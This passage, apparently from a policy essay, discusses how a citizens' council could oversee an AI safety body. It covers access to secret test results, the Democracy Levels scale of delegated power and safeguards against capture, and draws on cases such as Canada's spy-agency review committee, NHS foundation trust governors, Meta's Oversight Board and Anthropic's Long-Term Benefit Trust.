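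Evaluators qualified to staff the council are scarce, and most have worked for an AI company or a safety body, or may want to. Members could also come to rely on their staff as much as they would otherwise have relied on the safety body. The council should therefore be able to pay an outside team for a second opinion, and members should see the staff's doubts as well as their conclusions.

Having its own staff seems the most important of these remedies for an oversight council. Without staff, members would struggle to know which opposing experts to hear or which witnesses to call. A small council with a limited budget might do better to hold fewer meetings than to go without staff.

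Before giving a council any power, organisers could test whether lay members can find flaws in a technical report. They could take the report of an old evaluation, plant a serious flaw in some copies, and ask several groups of lay people to review either the flawed or the sound version. Some groups would have technical staff to help them, and others only a briefing. An actor or retired official could play an evasive director. Organisers could then compare how often each kind of group found the planted flaw and how often it wrongly reported a flaw in the sound version. This would be much stronger evidence than a survey of members' satisfaction with the process.

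### Dangerous findings, trade secrets and classified tests

Rose would leave matters "beyond public view", such as national security, to experts. The council would then be unable to oversee some of a safety body's most important decisions. It is better to ask why particular information is secret and how much of it members need.

Some findings would be dangerous to publish, such as a method for making a model give instructions for spreading a toxin. Council members would rarely need the method itself, but they would need to know how serious the evaluators thought the danger was, when the evaluators warned the company, what the company did and how long it took. Most of that can be made public once the company has fixed the problem, although instructions for making a weapon should stay secret permanently.

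Trade secrets mainly protect a company from its competitors. A company may have good reason to hide how it trains a model, but it also has a motive to call embarrassing information commercially sensitive. When Anthropic redacted METR's study of its AI research, for example, readers could not judge whether each cut was necessary. Council members could read such material under a confidentiality agreement, with a penalty for disclosure. The company should have the chance to explain why something is sensitive, but somebody else should decide whether the council may see it.

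Classified tests are the hardest case. Since 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's Claude in a classified setting to find out whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The test questions may reveal how such weapons work, and disclosing them could be a crime. A company cannot give a council access to this material, even by contract. The council would need either a law that grants access or an intermediary the government already trusts.

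### Who should see secret material

Giving every member a security clearance would keep the members equal, but it would also let the government vet the people who oversee one of its own agencies. Applicants with foreign relatives, debts or criminal records may be more likely to fail, which would make the council less representative of the public. Clearing every member would be close to impossible for a council with dozens of foreign citizens, because few governments would let them read about nuclear weapons.

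A larger council would also carry a greater risk of leaks. If each member independently had a 1 percent chance of leaking something in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63 percent for a council of 100 and 5 percent for a group of five.

A subgroup of five members with security clearance would be too small to reflect the country's population. If the five were drawn at random, there would be a 59 percent chance that none came from a group that makes up a tenth of the population. The other members would have to trust colleagues who couldn't explain their reasons. People who share secrets with an agency may also start to see the world as its staff do. Drawing the subgroup by lot from willing members and replacing it every year would reduce the last two problems, though each new group would need time to get clearance and learn the work.

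Redacted summaries let all members see the same material without clearances. Their weakness is that the safety body or company usually decides what to remove. An outsider could check these decisions by examining a random sample of the redactions. If 10 of 200 redactions were improper, a sample of 30 would have about an 81 percent chance of including at least one of them. A safety body that expected such checks every year would have good reason to redact less.

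An independent inspector with a security clearance could do this checking and answer members' questions, such as whether the secret evidence supports the published conclusion, without revealing the evidence. A skilled inspector would catch technical faults that a cleared subgroup might miss. But members would be relying on one expert's judgement, so the inspector should not come from the safety body or work there afterwards.

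### Canada's committee on its spy agency

Canada let outsiders oversee secret work for 35 years. In 1984 it created the Security Intelligence Review Committee to monitor its new domestic spy agency, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. The committee had three to five part-time members, who could not be serving in Parliament. Before the government appointed a member, the prime minister had to consult the leaders of the larger opposition parties. Members took an oath of secrecy, and the law gave them access to everything the agency held except cabinet secrets. They had a full-time research staff but no power to give the agency orders. The committee reported each year to a minister, who put the report before Parliament.

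From 2006 the agency stored and analysed data about communications that it had collected under court warrants, including data on people who posed no threat. The committee's 2014–15 report recommended that the agency tell the Federal Court, which had issued the warrants, how it kept and used such data. The court took up the matter and ruled in 2016 that the agency had illegally kept some of the data. The committee's part-time outsiders had helped to expose a problem that the judges had missed, but the practice had gone on for years despite the committee's wide access.

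The committee's members had access to secrets but were not always carefully selected. Its chair, the hospital administrator Arthur Porter, resigned in 2011 after a newspaper reported on his business dealings with an international lobbyist. The committee also could not follow information into other agencies, and in 2019 Canada replaced it with a body that can review national security work across the whole government.

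Many of the committee's members were former politicians, so its record does not prove that people chosen by lottery could do the same job. Still, the members were not professional intelligence analysts, and they relied on researchers who could spend months on one subject.

A British citizens' council could adapt this design. All its members would see redacted summaries, and an inspector would check a random sample of the redactions. If the inspector and the AI Security Institute disagreed about what the council should know, five cleared members would read the original and decide what to tell the others. They could not release anything that a court agreed was too dangerous. Their right of access should cover tests that the institute runs jointly with intelligence agencies. Otherwise, the institute could keep its most sensitive work from the council by asking another agency to hold the records.

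## Giving the council power over the body it watches

When Canada's review committee found a problem at the spy agency, it had to rely on a court or a minister to act. Designers of an oversight council have to decide whether that is enough and, if not, what further powers ordinary people should have over an expert body.

### Six powers, from asking to dismissing

The powers a council might have, from weakest to strongest, are:

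1. To ask. Members can question the safety body's director, who may answer vaguely or not at all.
2. To demand documents. The body must hand over test results, drafts and its correspondence with developers, subject to the rules on secret material.
3. To require a reasoned reply by a deadline. When the council recommends something, the body has, say, 30 days to accept it or explain in writing why it won't.
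4. To publish a finding. The council can tell the public what it concluded without getting the body to approve the wording.
5. To delay a decision. The council can hold up the clearance of a model for a fixed period while it gets answers.
6. To remove leaders. The council can dismiss the director or members of the board, or start a process in which someone else may do so.

The stronger powers depend on the weaker ones. A council that can dismiss a director but can't see documents would have to act on rumours or press reports. Mistakes in using the first four powers also do fairly little harm. Demanding the wrong document wastes a few hours of somebody's time, whereas a wrongful dismissal could deprive the safety body of its best scientist and make the next director afraid to admit mistakes.

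The power to delay a safety body's decision is useful only if someone has to wait for that decision. METR cannot stop a company from releasing a model, so holding up a METR report would delay the information but not the release. If a future regulator had to approve each release, a council could usefully delay an approval for two weeks. The council should not be able to delay a warning, because the public may need it at once and a council under industry influence could use the delay to suppress it.

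The power to remove leaders raises the problem of authorisation again, since nobody voted for members drawn by lot. A British citizens' council could instead have the right to trigger a vote in Parliament on whether the director should stay. This would be weaker than the power to dismiss, but a director would still have to take it seriously. Even full removal power can go unused for years, as it has at ICANN.

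### The Democracy Levels

It also matters how much of a decision the safety body has handed over. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale for this called the Democracy Levels. At the lowest level, L0, all the formal power stays with a "unilateral authority", an organisation that can take a certain decision without anyone else's approval. Each higher level gives one more role to a democratic process such as a citizens' assembly. At L1 the process informs the decision, and at L2 it specifies exactly what the decision should be. Its decisions become binding at L3 and start automatically at L4. At L5 the democratic system also decides when and how to use such processes. The scale is based partly on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, which describe how much of the driving the car does.

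An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. An AI company might let the public specify its release policy at L2, with a right of veto, and set its models' rules of behaviour at L4. A binding decision can also have an expiry date. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's Oversight Board at L4 when it rules on individual posts but at L1 when it gives policy advice. They rate Anthropic's experiment with a publicly written constitution as arguably L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit the public's principles and why it might reject them. It could have reached L3 if Anthropic had also committed to adopting the result.

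### A withheld test result

Suppose a national safety institute runs five tests on a new model. The model passes four, but in the fifth it helps a tester with no special training break into a copy of a hospital's computer network. The developer asks the institute not to publish this result, arguing that publicity would attract attackers. The institute agrees and leaves all mention of the fifth test out of its report.

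| Level | How the institute shares the decision | What a citizens' council can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | It doesn't. | Nothing formal. Members can complain publicly if they hear about the test. |
| L1 | It asks for advice when it wants to, on a question it chooses, and interprets the answer as it likes. | Recommend, if asked, that the institute publish every failed test. The institute can thank the members and carry on. |
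| L2 | The council writes a decision that is ready to use. It takes effect unless the institute amends or vetoes it through a process, or on grounds, fixed beforehand. | Write a rule that the institute must publish every failed test, minus any details that would help an attacker. The institute must obey the rule or openly overrule it. |
| L3 | The council's decision is binding if it is feasible and within the question put to the council. | Order publication, but only if the institute has referred the matter. |
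| L4 | A binding process starts automatically when a stated condition is met. | Order publication. Every request from a developer to withhold a result goes to the council. |

At L5 the council would also control the condition that starts the process, jointly with other institutions that could check the council. For example, if members suspected that the institute was abandoning tests halfway to avoid failures, the council might add abandoned tests to the condition.

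Moving from L1 to L2 makes a large difference in the hospital test. At L1 the institute can ignore the council without consequence, while at L2 it can overrule the council only on one of the agreed grounds, which presumably would not include a request from the developer. But if the grounds include anything "commercially sensitive", the institute can veto almost any rule, and the council has no more power in practice than it had at L1.

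L3 is of limited help because an institute that wants to hide a result will not ask the council to rule on it. Any general rule the council had already made at L3 would still apply, but a case that no rule covered would never reach the members. L4 solves this if the members find out when a developer has made a request, which requires someone to log each request and someone outside the institute to check the log.

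A council at L4 without access to the institute's correspondence might therefore achieve less than a council at L1 with the right to demand documents and publish findings. The L1 council could discover the fifth test and tell the public about it, even though it could not order the institute to do anything. Any assessment of a council should consider both its level and its powers to get information.

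### Why more power can do harm

Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving to a higher level is risky if the participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, or if outsiders can manipulate the process, because the authority may then have bound itself to a bad decision. They expect a backlash if somebody subverts a process or a decision that sounded good turns out to do harm. People might then lose trust in the whole idea, which would be worse than starting slowly.

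Suppose the council in the example is at L4 and one outside expert briefs it. The expert thinks the public has a right to know everything and forgets to mention that the report names the type of hospital software the model attacked. The members order full publication, and within a week criminals try the same attack on real hospitals. The institute could have ignored the advice at L1 or vetoed the decision on safety grounds at L2, but it has neither option at L4.

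Ovadya and colleagues suggest judging a process on three things before giving it more power. The first is its quality, including whether the members represent the public, understand the issue and reach decisions that someone could carry out. The second is whether the authority can hand over the decision, which may require a change in the law. The third is outside support, such as whether the public knows about the process and whether independent watchdogs follow what happens to its decisions. Ovadya and colleagues also list questions for choosing a level. For instance, effects on people outside the organisation are a reason to choose a higher level, and emergencies a lower one. L4 and L5 also need funding every year, because nobody knows when the next decision will come.

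In the hospital case, the answers to some of these questions would support giving the council power. Withholding the result affects patients who had no say in the decision, and experts would probably disagree about whether to publish. But a report on a serious weakness may be urgent, and few councils would have shown that they could handle such a report.

A safety body could also use the warning as an excuse, since it can always say that its council isn't ready. And capable people may not want to spend their weekends on a council that everyone ignores. Setting the conditions for promotion at the start would help. A new council might have full rights to documents and publication from its first day, but only advise on what the safety body should do. If outside reviewers found after two years that the council's briefings were balanced and its recommendations usable, the rules on publishing test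 results would move to L2. If the reviewers found serious faults, they would have to name them so that the council could fix them and try again.

### NICE's Citizens Council

Two British institutions show what happens when a council has good conditions for discussion but little power, or a lot of power but a weak connection to the public. The first was a council at NICE, the agency that assesses whether treatments work well enough to justify their cost to the National Health Service (NHS).

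NICE set up its Citizens Council in 2002 with 30 members chosen to reflect the population. They met for a few days at a time, heard from witnesses and advised on values, but did not assess individual drugs. One early question was whether a patient's age should affect access to treatment. The members thought age should matter only where it changes a treatment's likely benefits or risks, and NICE's later guidance took a similar position.

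NICE did not follow the council on the "rule of rescue", the impulse to spend whatever it takes to save an identifiable person from imminent death. In 2006 most of the council's members supported some version of the rule for exceptional cases. NICE decided against adopting one, explaining that the money would come from other patients who had nobody to speak for them. The decision may well have been right, but the members had no way to make NICE reconsider it. The council was at L1 on the Democracy Levels scale.

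Researchers followed the council closely during its first two and a half years. *Reactions, reflections and reworkings* (2022), a chapter first published in 2006, reports that NICE spent a great deal of time adjusting how the council worked. The changes gave members more room to develop their own expertise, and real deliberation increased perceptibly, although important problems remained. The council also had to suit NICE's purposes and look credible to the outside groups NICE dealt with.

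NICE redesigned the council that advised it in response to its own needs. That is acceptable for an advisory panel, and working hard to improve a council deserves some credit, especially as the first meetings of any such body are likely to go badly. But if an AI safety body could change its council's format after each uncomfortable meeting, the council would gradually challenge it less.

NICE later replaced the council with a programme called NICE Listens, which recruits a separate group of people for each subject. No law required NICE to keep the council, so it could make the change without asking Parliament. The change alone does not show whether NICE thought the council had too little influence, cost too much or was no longer needed. A good argument for the new format is that fresh groups are less likely to become insiders. However, a group that disbands after finishing its report cannot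 ask a year later what happened to its advice.

### Governors in NHS hospitals

NHS foundation trusts, which run many of England's hospitals and other health services, have councils with much more power. The government created the trusts in 2004 to be more independent of ministers and more accountable to local people. Staff, patients and local residents can become members of a trust and elect most of its council of governors. Local authorities and other partner organisations appoint the rest.

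The governors appoint, and can remove, the chair and the other non-executive directors, the part-time board members whose job is to challenge the managers. A trust also needs the governors' approval to appoint a new chief executive, merge, change its constitution or enter any transaction that the constitution defines as significant. LabourList's *Labour must not weaken democratic accountability in the NHS* (2026), by a governor of two London trusts, calls these powers part of the trusts' "democratic fabric".

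The voting rules make the strongest powers hard to use. Three-quarters of all governors must agree to remove a non-executive director. On a council of 32, that is 24 votes, so if eight governors miss the meeting, a single opponent can save the director. A merger needs the approval of more than half of all governors, or 17 out of 32, while a significant transaction needs only a majority of those who vote. Governors cannot delegate any of these decisions to a smaller group, according to NHS England's *Addendum to your statutory duties*, so they have to wait for a meeting of the full council.

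Official guidance narrows the powers further. Governors have a legal veto over mergers and large transactions, but NHS England tells them that they should not unreasonably withhold consent if the directors have carried out proper checks and considered the public's interests. Governors may therefore be expected to approve a plan they think is bad, unless they can establish that the directors skipped those checks or did not consider the public's interests.

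This guidance has some merit, because lay people may be better at judging whether a board listened to patients than whether a merger will save money. But the governors get most of their information about the process from the board. An AI council under similar guidance would have to accept a thorough, well-documented decision to clear a dangerous model if the institute had followed its own procedures.

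### Half the elections had no contest

The governors' claim to authority comes from their election, and the best-known study of those elections is discouraging. For *10 years after NHS Foundation Trusts were created*, Berry (2014) collected data on 364 elections held in 2013 by 60 trusts, about 40 percent of all foundation trusts at the time. Exactly half of the elections were uncontested because there were no more candidates than posts. Of the 595 posts, 55 stayed empty.

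Where members did get to vote, average turnout was 20.4 percent. Turnout in elections for public governors ranged from 2.9 to 50.7 percent. In one election for a governor to represent young mental health patients, four candidates received three votes in total. Only 13 of the 60 trusts published full results and notices of coming elections on their websites. Berry had to use freedom of information requests for the rest, and some trusts refused to name the losing candidates, while one refused to name the winners.

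These percentages also exclude non-members. King's College Hospital has more than 20,000 voting members and treats a million patients a year, according to LabourList. If a fifth of those members voted, about 4,000 people would choose the governors who represent a million patients.

Berry found no clear explanation in the age, type or size of the trusts. Newer trusts did somewhat better, possibly because they had learned from older ones. Berry concluded that the experiment had failed and suggested, among other remedies, giving governors more power so that people would see a point in voting. This conflicts with Ovadya and colleagues' advice to improve a process before strengthening it. The governors' record gives Berry's remedy limited support at best, since governors already had the strong power to dismiss directors and this did not persuade many people to vote, though perhaps few knew about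 it.

The data are now 13 years old, and turnout measures the governors' mandate rather than their influence. A governor elected with 50 votes might still ask a question that exposes a failing ward.

### What governors achieved

The evidence on influence is thinner and comes mostly from people with a stake in the answer. NHS Providers, the trusts' membership association, discussed doing without governors with chairs, non-executive directors, company secretaries and others. Its *Beyond Councils of Governors* (2026) reports that participants thought governors could be very effective on subjects such as executive pay. They also said that governors elected by staff had given boards early warning of pressures inside hospitals during the Covid pandemic. Some of these participants were directors whom governors appoint and can remove, so their praise is stronger evidence than governors' praise of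 themselves, though it may also mean that the governors caused them little trouble.

The same people described serious weaknesses. Governors get little training and may rely on their own experience of a hospital instead of finding out what other patients think. At some trusts, governors visited wards and reported what they saw, but their comments fell into a "black hole". Much depended on whether the board wanted to listen, and NHS Providers says the council could become symbolic where it didn't.

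MPs heard similar complaints in a committee debate on 30 June 2026. The Labour MP Peter Prinsley said that governors had sometimes been disappointed by how little influence they had, and asked for examples of governors who had changed what a trust did. The Conservative Gregory Stafford, who wanted to keep governors, gave no examples and agreed that in many cases they lacked "teeth" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 29*, 2026). Yet governors have substantial powers in law.

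Governors have had smaller successes. LabourList reports that one spent nine months photographing parking problems until the trust found a solution. An AI council would need the same persistence, but the governor got results by gathering evidence and continuing to press the trust, which requires no power to dismiss anyone.

### The bill to abolish governors

The government now plans to remove the legal requirement for councils of governors. It introduced the Health Bill on 14 May 2026 (UK Parliament, *Health Bill*, 2026). The bill would abolish the trusts' memberships and elections as well as the governors (Browne Jacobson, *How the Health Bill fundamentally changes the NHS*).

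Ministers give two main reasons. They call the governors a "one-size-fits-all" arrangement and want each trust to find its own way of involving patients. They also argue that some of the governors' work, including reviewing major transactions, partly duplicates what NHS England does. The government's fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), adds that trusts may keep the parts of their current arrangements that work well. However, trusts cannot keep the governors' legal authority. The health secretary will appoint, suspend and remove the chairs and non-executive directors, and will approve changes to a trust's constitution.

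Opposition MPs objected that this moves power away from local people. Helen Morgan, a Liberal Democrat, said one minister would be responsible for 143 chairs and about 1,000 non-executive directors, which could cause delays and let a future minister fill the boards with political allies. Caroline Johnson, a Conservative, said a remote politician would control a trust's internal watchdog. The health minister, Karin Smyth, replied that ministers answer to Parliament and voters. The committee approved the clause, according to TheyWorkForYou.

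By mid-November the bill had passed from the Commons to the House of Lords, according to Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026). Governors therefore still had their powers. NHS Providers says the timetable would allow the change to become law by 1 April 2027, but warns that neither its passage nor its timing is certain.

A statute protected the governors better than NICE's goodwill protected the Citizens Council, because the government has to get a bill through both houses to abolish them. But it did not protect them from a government with a majority. Ministers can easily describe a council elected on a low turnout as bureaucracy. To survive, an AI council would need people outside it who would object if it were abolished. It would also need a job that nobody else was doing, so that ministers could not call it duplication.

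### Belgium's permanent council

A council that cannot give orders can still be hard to ignore if the law requires someone to answer it. The German-speaking Community of Belgium, a self-governing region of about 80,000 people, has tried this since 2019. Its parliament created a permanent citizens' council of 24 people who serve staggered 18-month terms. The council chooses a subject and calls a citizens' assembly, selected by a new lottery, to study it. The council does not write recommendations itself. The first assembly considered working and living conditions in care.

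When an assembly finishes, its members present their recommendations to a parliamentary committee at a public meeting. The committee and the responsible minister then have to say whether and how they will carry out each one, and give reasons for any they reject. They discuss this reply with the citizens in public. The council tracks what happens next, and the politicians have to report on progress at a later meeting.

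The system resembles L1 in that none of the recommendations is binding. But it differs from ordinary consultation because the government does not choose every subject or decide when to ask. Ovadya and colleagues associate the power to start a process with L4, and the council has some of that power. This combination doesn't match any single level on their scale, and may be close to what an AI council needs in its early years.

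Politicians can meet every deadline and still change very little. They might accept a recommendation in principle, or say that a similar policy is already under way. The follow-up meeting lets citizens challenge such answers, but it works only if somebody has kept good records and the members know the subject well enough to press the point. The region is also so small that a minister may meet council members in the supermarket, whereas the director of a national safety institute would probably never see them outside meetings.

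An AI council could copy the sequence with shorter deadlines. The safety body might have 30 days to reply to each recommendation, with a public session two weeks later to defend its reply and a second session after six months. If the body missed a deadline, the council could publish its own account, and Parliament's select committee would have to call the director to explain.

### How many of France's 149 proposals survived

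France's climate convention had no such follow-up in law, only President Macron's promise to pass its proposals on unfiltered. The members worked with lawyers to put many of their 149 proposals into usable form, so the promise made the convention look like L2 or higher. But nobody had agreed beforehand on what grounds the president could reject a proposal. After the members finished, Macron rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends.

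The government said that about 100 of the convention's proposals were wholly or partly in force or on their way. The environmental news site Reporterre calculated in March 2021 that the government had taken up only about a tenth of the proposals unchanged. Both counts could be accurate, because only the government's includes partial adoption and promises.

The rule on domestic flights shows the difficulty. The members wanted to end flights on routes where the train takes less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared several busy routes. A minister can count this as an adopted proposal even though a critic can call it a broken promise. Similarly, the members asked for a crime of "ecocide", or severe damage to the environment, but parliament created a lesser offence with the same name.

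Neither count measures how much the surviving proposals reduce emissions, which is what most people would care about. A government could adopt 140 small proposals and reject the nine that would cut emissions most. The members seem to have seen it this way. At their last session, they gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken their proposals into account, and an even lower mark for whether its decisions would meet the emissions target.

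An oversight council can avoid some of this argument by agreeing first on the labels it could give each recommendation: adopted in full, adopted with changes, already planned, rejected or unanswered. Before the safety body replied, the members would also mark the five or so recommendations they considered most important. The members should decide which label applies, and the safety body could publish any disagreement next to it. In the hospital case, suppose the council recommends publishing every failed test and the institute agrees to publish failures "where appropriate". That would count as adopted with changes, and at the next session the members would want to know how often the institute had found publication appropriate.

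### Signs that a power exists only on paper

These cases suggest some things to look for in the rules of a proposed council, or in the record of an existing one:

- The safety body decides when the council may use the power. An institute that chooses which disputes to refer will keep back the awkward ones.
- The permitted reasons for using a veto are so narrow that members must approve decisions they think are wrong.
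- The threshold is out of reach once absences and empty seats are taken into account.
- A missed deadline has no consequence, or a reply of "noted" is enough to meet it.
- No named person has to act on what members report.
- Another authority holds the same power and would be expected to use it first.
- The safety body can redesign or close the council by itself.
- Nobody can name a decision that changed because of the council.

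A director who knows that the council will ask about a withheld result may decide to publish it, and the council's records will not show this influence. To find such cases, a reviewer could ask the safety body's staff in confidence whether they have ever changed a plan because of how the council might react. If nobody can think of an example, the power is probably not deterring anyone.

A council could also practise using its powers before it needs them. Once a year, an outside reviewer could pick an old safety test at random, and the members would request all its records, demand a written explanation of one decision and draft a finding. The reviewer would time each step and note any missing documents. With the safety body's agreement, the exercise could include a mock vote to delay a release. If the members could not assemble enough people for a meeting within a week, they could ask Parliament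 to change the rules before a dangerous model was waiting for approval.

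## Keeping the council independent and answerable to the public

A council is captured when it comes to serve the party it oversees or another special interest. Better powers are then of little use, because the council no longer wants to use them. Capture rarely requires a bribe, since members can come to trust a friendly director and gradually begin repeating what the director tells them.

### Seven ways in

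| Way in | How it works | Safeguard | Cost of the safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Funding | Whoever pays the council hints at paying less | Parliament fixes the budget for several years | A wasteful council keeps its money |
| Secretariat | Permanent staff know more than members and outlast them | Members hire the head of staff and can dismiss that person | New members may sack someone good |
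| Agenda | The safety body keeps awkward subjects off it | A minority of members or a public petition can add a subject | Less time for more important work |
| Experts | One side picks who briefs the members | Members and outside critics choose some witnesses | Longer hearings and some poor witnesses |
| Reappointment | Members please whoever can give them another term | A single term | Members leave just as they become skilled |
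| Later jobs | A company lets it be known that it is hiring | A ban on working for the companies concerned | Qualified people refuse to join |
| Bribery | A company pays for votes | Declarations of income, and criminal penalties | Members lose some privacy |

A citizens' council needs only a small budget by the standards of the AI industry. Climate Assembly UK cost about £520,000, or less than £5,000 for each of its 108 members. The House of Commons paid £120,000 and two charitable foundations paid the rest. One of them, the European Climate Foundation, campaigns for lower emissions, so anyone who disliked the assembly's conclusions could complain about who had funded it. An assembly on AI would face the same complaint if it took money from a donor who had grown rich on AI shares.

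A permanent council costs much more. Meta gave its Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, an initial $130 million meant to last about six years, or roughly $22 million a year. A citizens' council could cost less. As a rough illustration, 100 members working 24 days a year at £400 a day each for pay, travel and hotels would cost £960,000. Fifteen staff at £90,000 each would add £1.35 million and outside tests £700,000, for a total of about £3 million a year.

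An endowment would protect that money from annual threats. If investments earn 4 percent a year after inflation, the council would need £75 million at the start, which AI companies could easily afford. Anthropic has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. At the $1.5 trillion valuation given in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, that would be worth $75 billion. But if the council held a company's shares, it would gain money whenever their value rose, and a harsh finding could shrink its budget. It would have to sell the shares at once, though people would still remember where the money came from.

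Jobs at AI companies are more of a temptation for the council's staff than for its members. A retired bus driver is unlikely to be offered one, but the technical staff could probably multiply their pay by taking one. A long ban on such moves would put off the few people qualified for the work. A gentler option would be to pay staff for six months after they leave, on condition that they don't work in the industry during that time. With three departures a year, this would cost about £135,000 a year.

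Bribery is cheapest when a vote is close. If a council of 100 would censure a safety body by 55 votes to 45, five changed votes produce a tie and the motion fails. Suppose each member who is offered money has a 30 percent chance of reporting it. A briber who approaches five members has an 83 percent chance of being reported. On a council of 12 that is split seven to five, one bribe is enough to block the motion, and the chance of being reported is only 30 percent.

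The Athenians assigned jurors to courts on the morning of the trial, so that nobody knew in advance whom to bribe. A council could let all its members hear a case, then choose half of them by lot on the day of the vote to decide it. A briber would have to pay about twice as many people for the same effect. But the other half would have done weeks of work without getting a vote, and close decisions would depend more on luck.

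None of this stops members from coming to like the people they oversee. To detect that, an outside reviewer could give the same past case to members in their first month and to members in their last. If the departing members were consistently more lenient, they might have learned something the newcomers had not, or they might have grown too close to the safety body. Asking them for their reasons would help show which.

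### Meta's Oversight Board

Three companies have set up outside overseers of different kinds, and a useful thing to ask about each is who could dismiss the overseers.

Meta pays the Oversight Board's members indirectly, through a trust that funds the company that runs the Board. It added another $150 million to the trust in 2022. Meta appoints the trustees. It also picked the Board's first co-chairs, who helped it choose the other original members. Under the Board's charter, serving members now propose new ones and the trustees appoint them, for up to three three-year terms. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a ruling.

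That last rule is worth copying. Meta cannot easily remove one awkward member, and it cannot take back money already in the trust. It can decline to add more, which would eventually end the whole Board.

Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to reply publicly to the Board's policy advice. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The Board complained a few months later that the company had acted hastily, but it had no power over the decision. An AI council would be in the same position if it could correct individual test reports but had no say over which dangers the safety body tested for.

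Frazier thinks the Board was still having trouble establishing itself as of June 2026. Its members are mostly elite lawyers, former policymakers and people from large campaign groups, with no direct connection to Meta's users. It cannot keep up with the number of appeals, and critics say it picks cases that are in the news. Frazier also thinks few people would rather have Congress decide what Facebook removes. Abiri grants that the Board's procedures can make Meta's decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they cannot justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

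### Google's nine-day council

Google announced an external council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019, with eight members and plans for four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Others objected to a member who headed a drone company. One member resigned. On 4 April Google closed the council, which had never met.

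Google could dismiss these overseers at any time. It had also chosen each of them, so critics could treat each appointment as an endorsement. A lottery might well have selected someone with James's opinions, but nobody would have chosen that person, so employees would have had less to protest about.

Overseers whose positions are insecure can still resign. A mass resignation gets attention, but a board can use it only once. In June 2022, nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting them. Axon paused the project within days.

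### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has more formal power than either of these bodies. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original 2023 design. Five trustees with no financial stake in the company hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of its directors, and eventually a majority. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Anthropic later explained that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors in consultation with the company. According to Anthropic's announcement, the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to the board in April 2026.

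Outsiders knew little about the trust's rules until the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described them as undisclosed in late October. The securities filing that followed gave the trust less than full control of a board majority. Boston 25 News reports that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect another three, with the founders holding 50.1 percent of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) credits the trust with four seats, but the fourth depends on the committee's consent.

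The committee's make-up is odd for an overseer. Nasdaq normally requires an independent nominating committee but exempts any "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most of the board. According to KSL, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's formal majority therefore made it easier for the company to set up a committee that can keep the trust from having a working majority.

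Suppose the trustees believe a new model is too dangerous, and the chief executive wants to release it. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and they do not run the company day to day. They could replace their three directors with people who oppose the release, but the other four directors could still approve it by four votes to three. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on a risky release, so the question might not even reach the board.

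The trustees can decline to re-elect a colleague. The 2023 design also lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong, which is a fair reason, but it gives the people the trust is supposed to restrain some power over it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The public cannot remove a trustee or require one to answer a question.

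The founders' special vote will eventually end. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company cancels the founders' share. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors, and without the main competing source of power, it would matter far more that trustees choose their own successors.

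The trust has also lost its specialists in keeping AI under human control, according to a forum comment by the business ethicist Kingston, who counted three trustees in mid-2026. The remaining three were the head of a global health charity, a foreign policy expert and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, but Mowshowitz calls it a good governance body rather than an AI safety one.

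An organisation's dependence on its staff and funders can also matter more than legal control. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker recounts. No employee or investor could vote on those directors' seats. A citizens' council that removed a popular director could face a similar revolt at the safety body, so it would be wise to publish its evidence before acting.

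### Whether companies use the public to buy legitimacy

Companies have also invited the public to take part directly, as Meta did with its community forums and Anthropic with its publicly written constitution. Critics suspect that such exercises mainly serve to win goodwill. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a speech by the organisation's head, Claudia Chwalisz, who said that AI companies set the agenda and leave important questions off it, and that the results never bind them. She added that some exercises took place only online, drew on narrow samples or screened out people who knew nothing about AI. Chwalisz asked whether a process commissioned by the organisation it is meant to govern can ever be real oversight, or only a sophisticated search for legitimacy.

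Frazier calls the same danger "participation washing" and cites an early case at Facebook, which once let users vote on its policies but drew too few voters for the results to count. In the last vote, in 2012, the result would have bound the company only if 30 percent of its roughly one billion users had taken part. About 670,000 did, fewer than one in a thousand. Nearly nine in ten of them opposed the proposed changes, which included abolishing the voting system, but Facebook made the changes anyway.

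A company can benefit from consulting the public even if it never ignores a result, because it can tell legislators that it has already done so. This can weaken the case for a law that would cost the company far more than holding a weekend of discussions.

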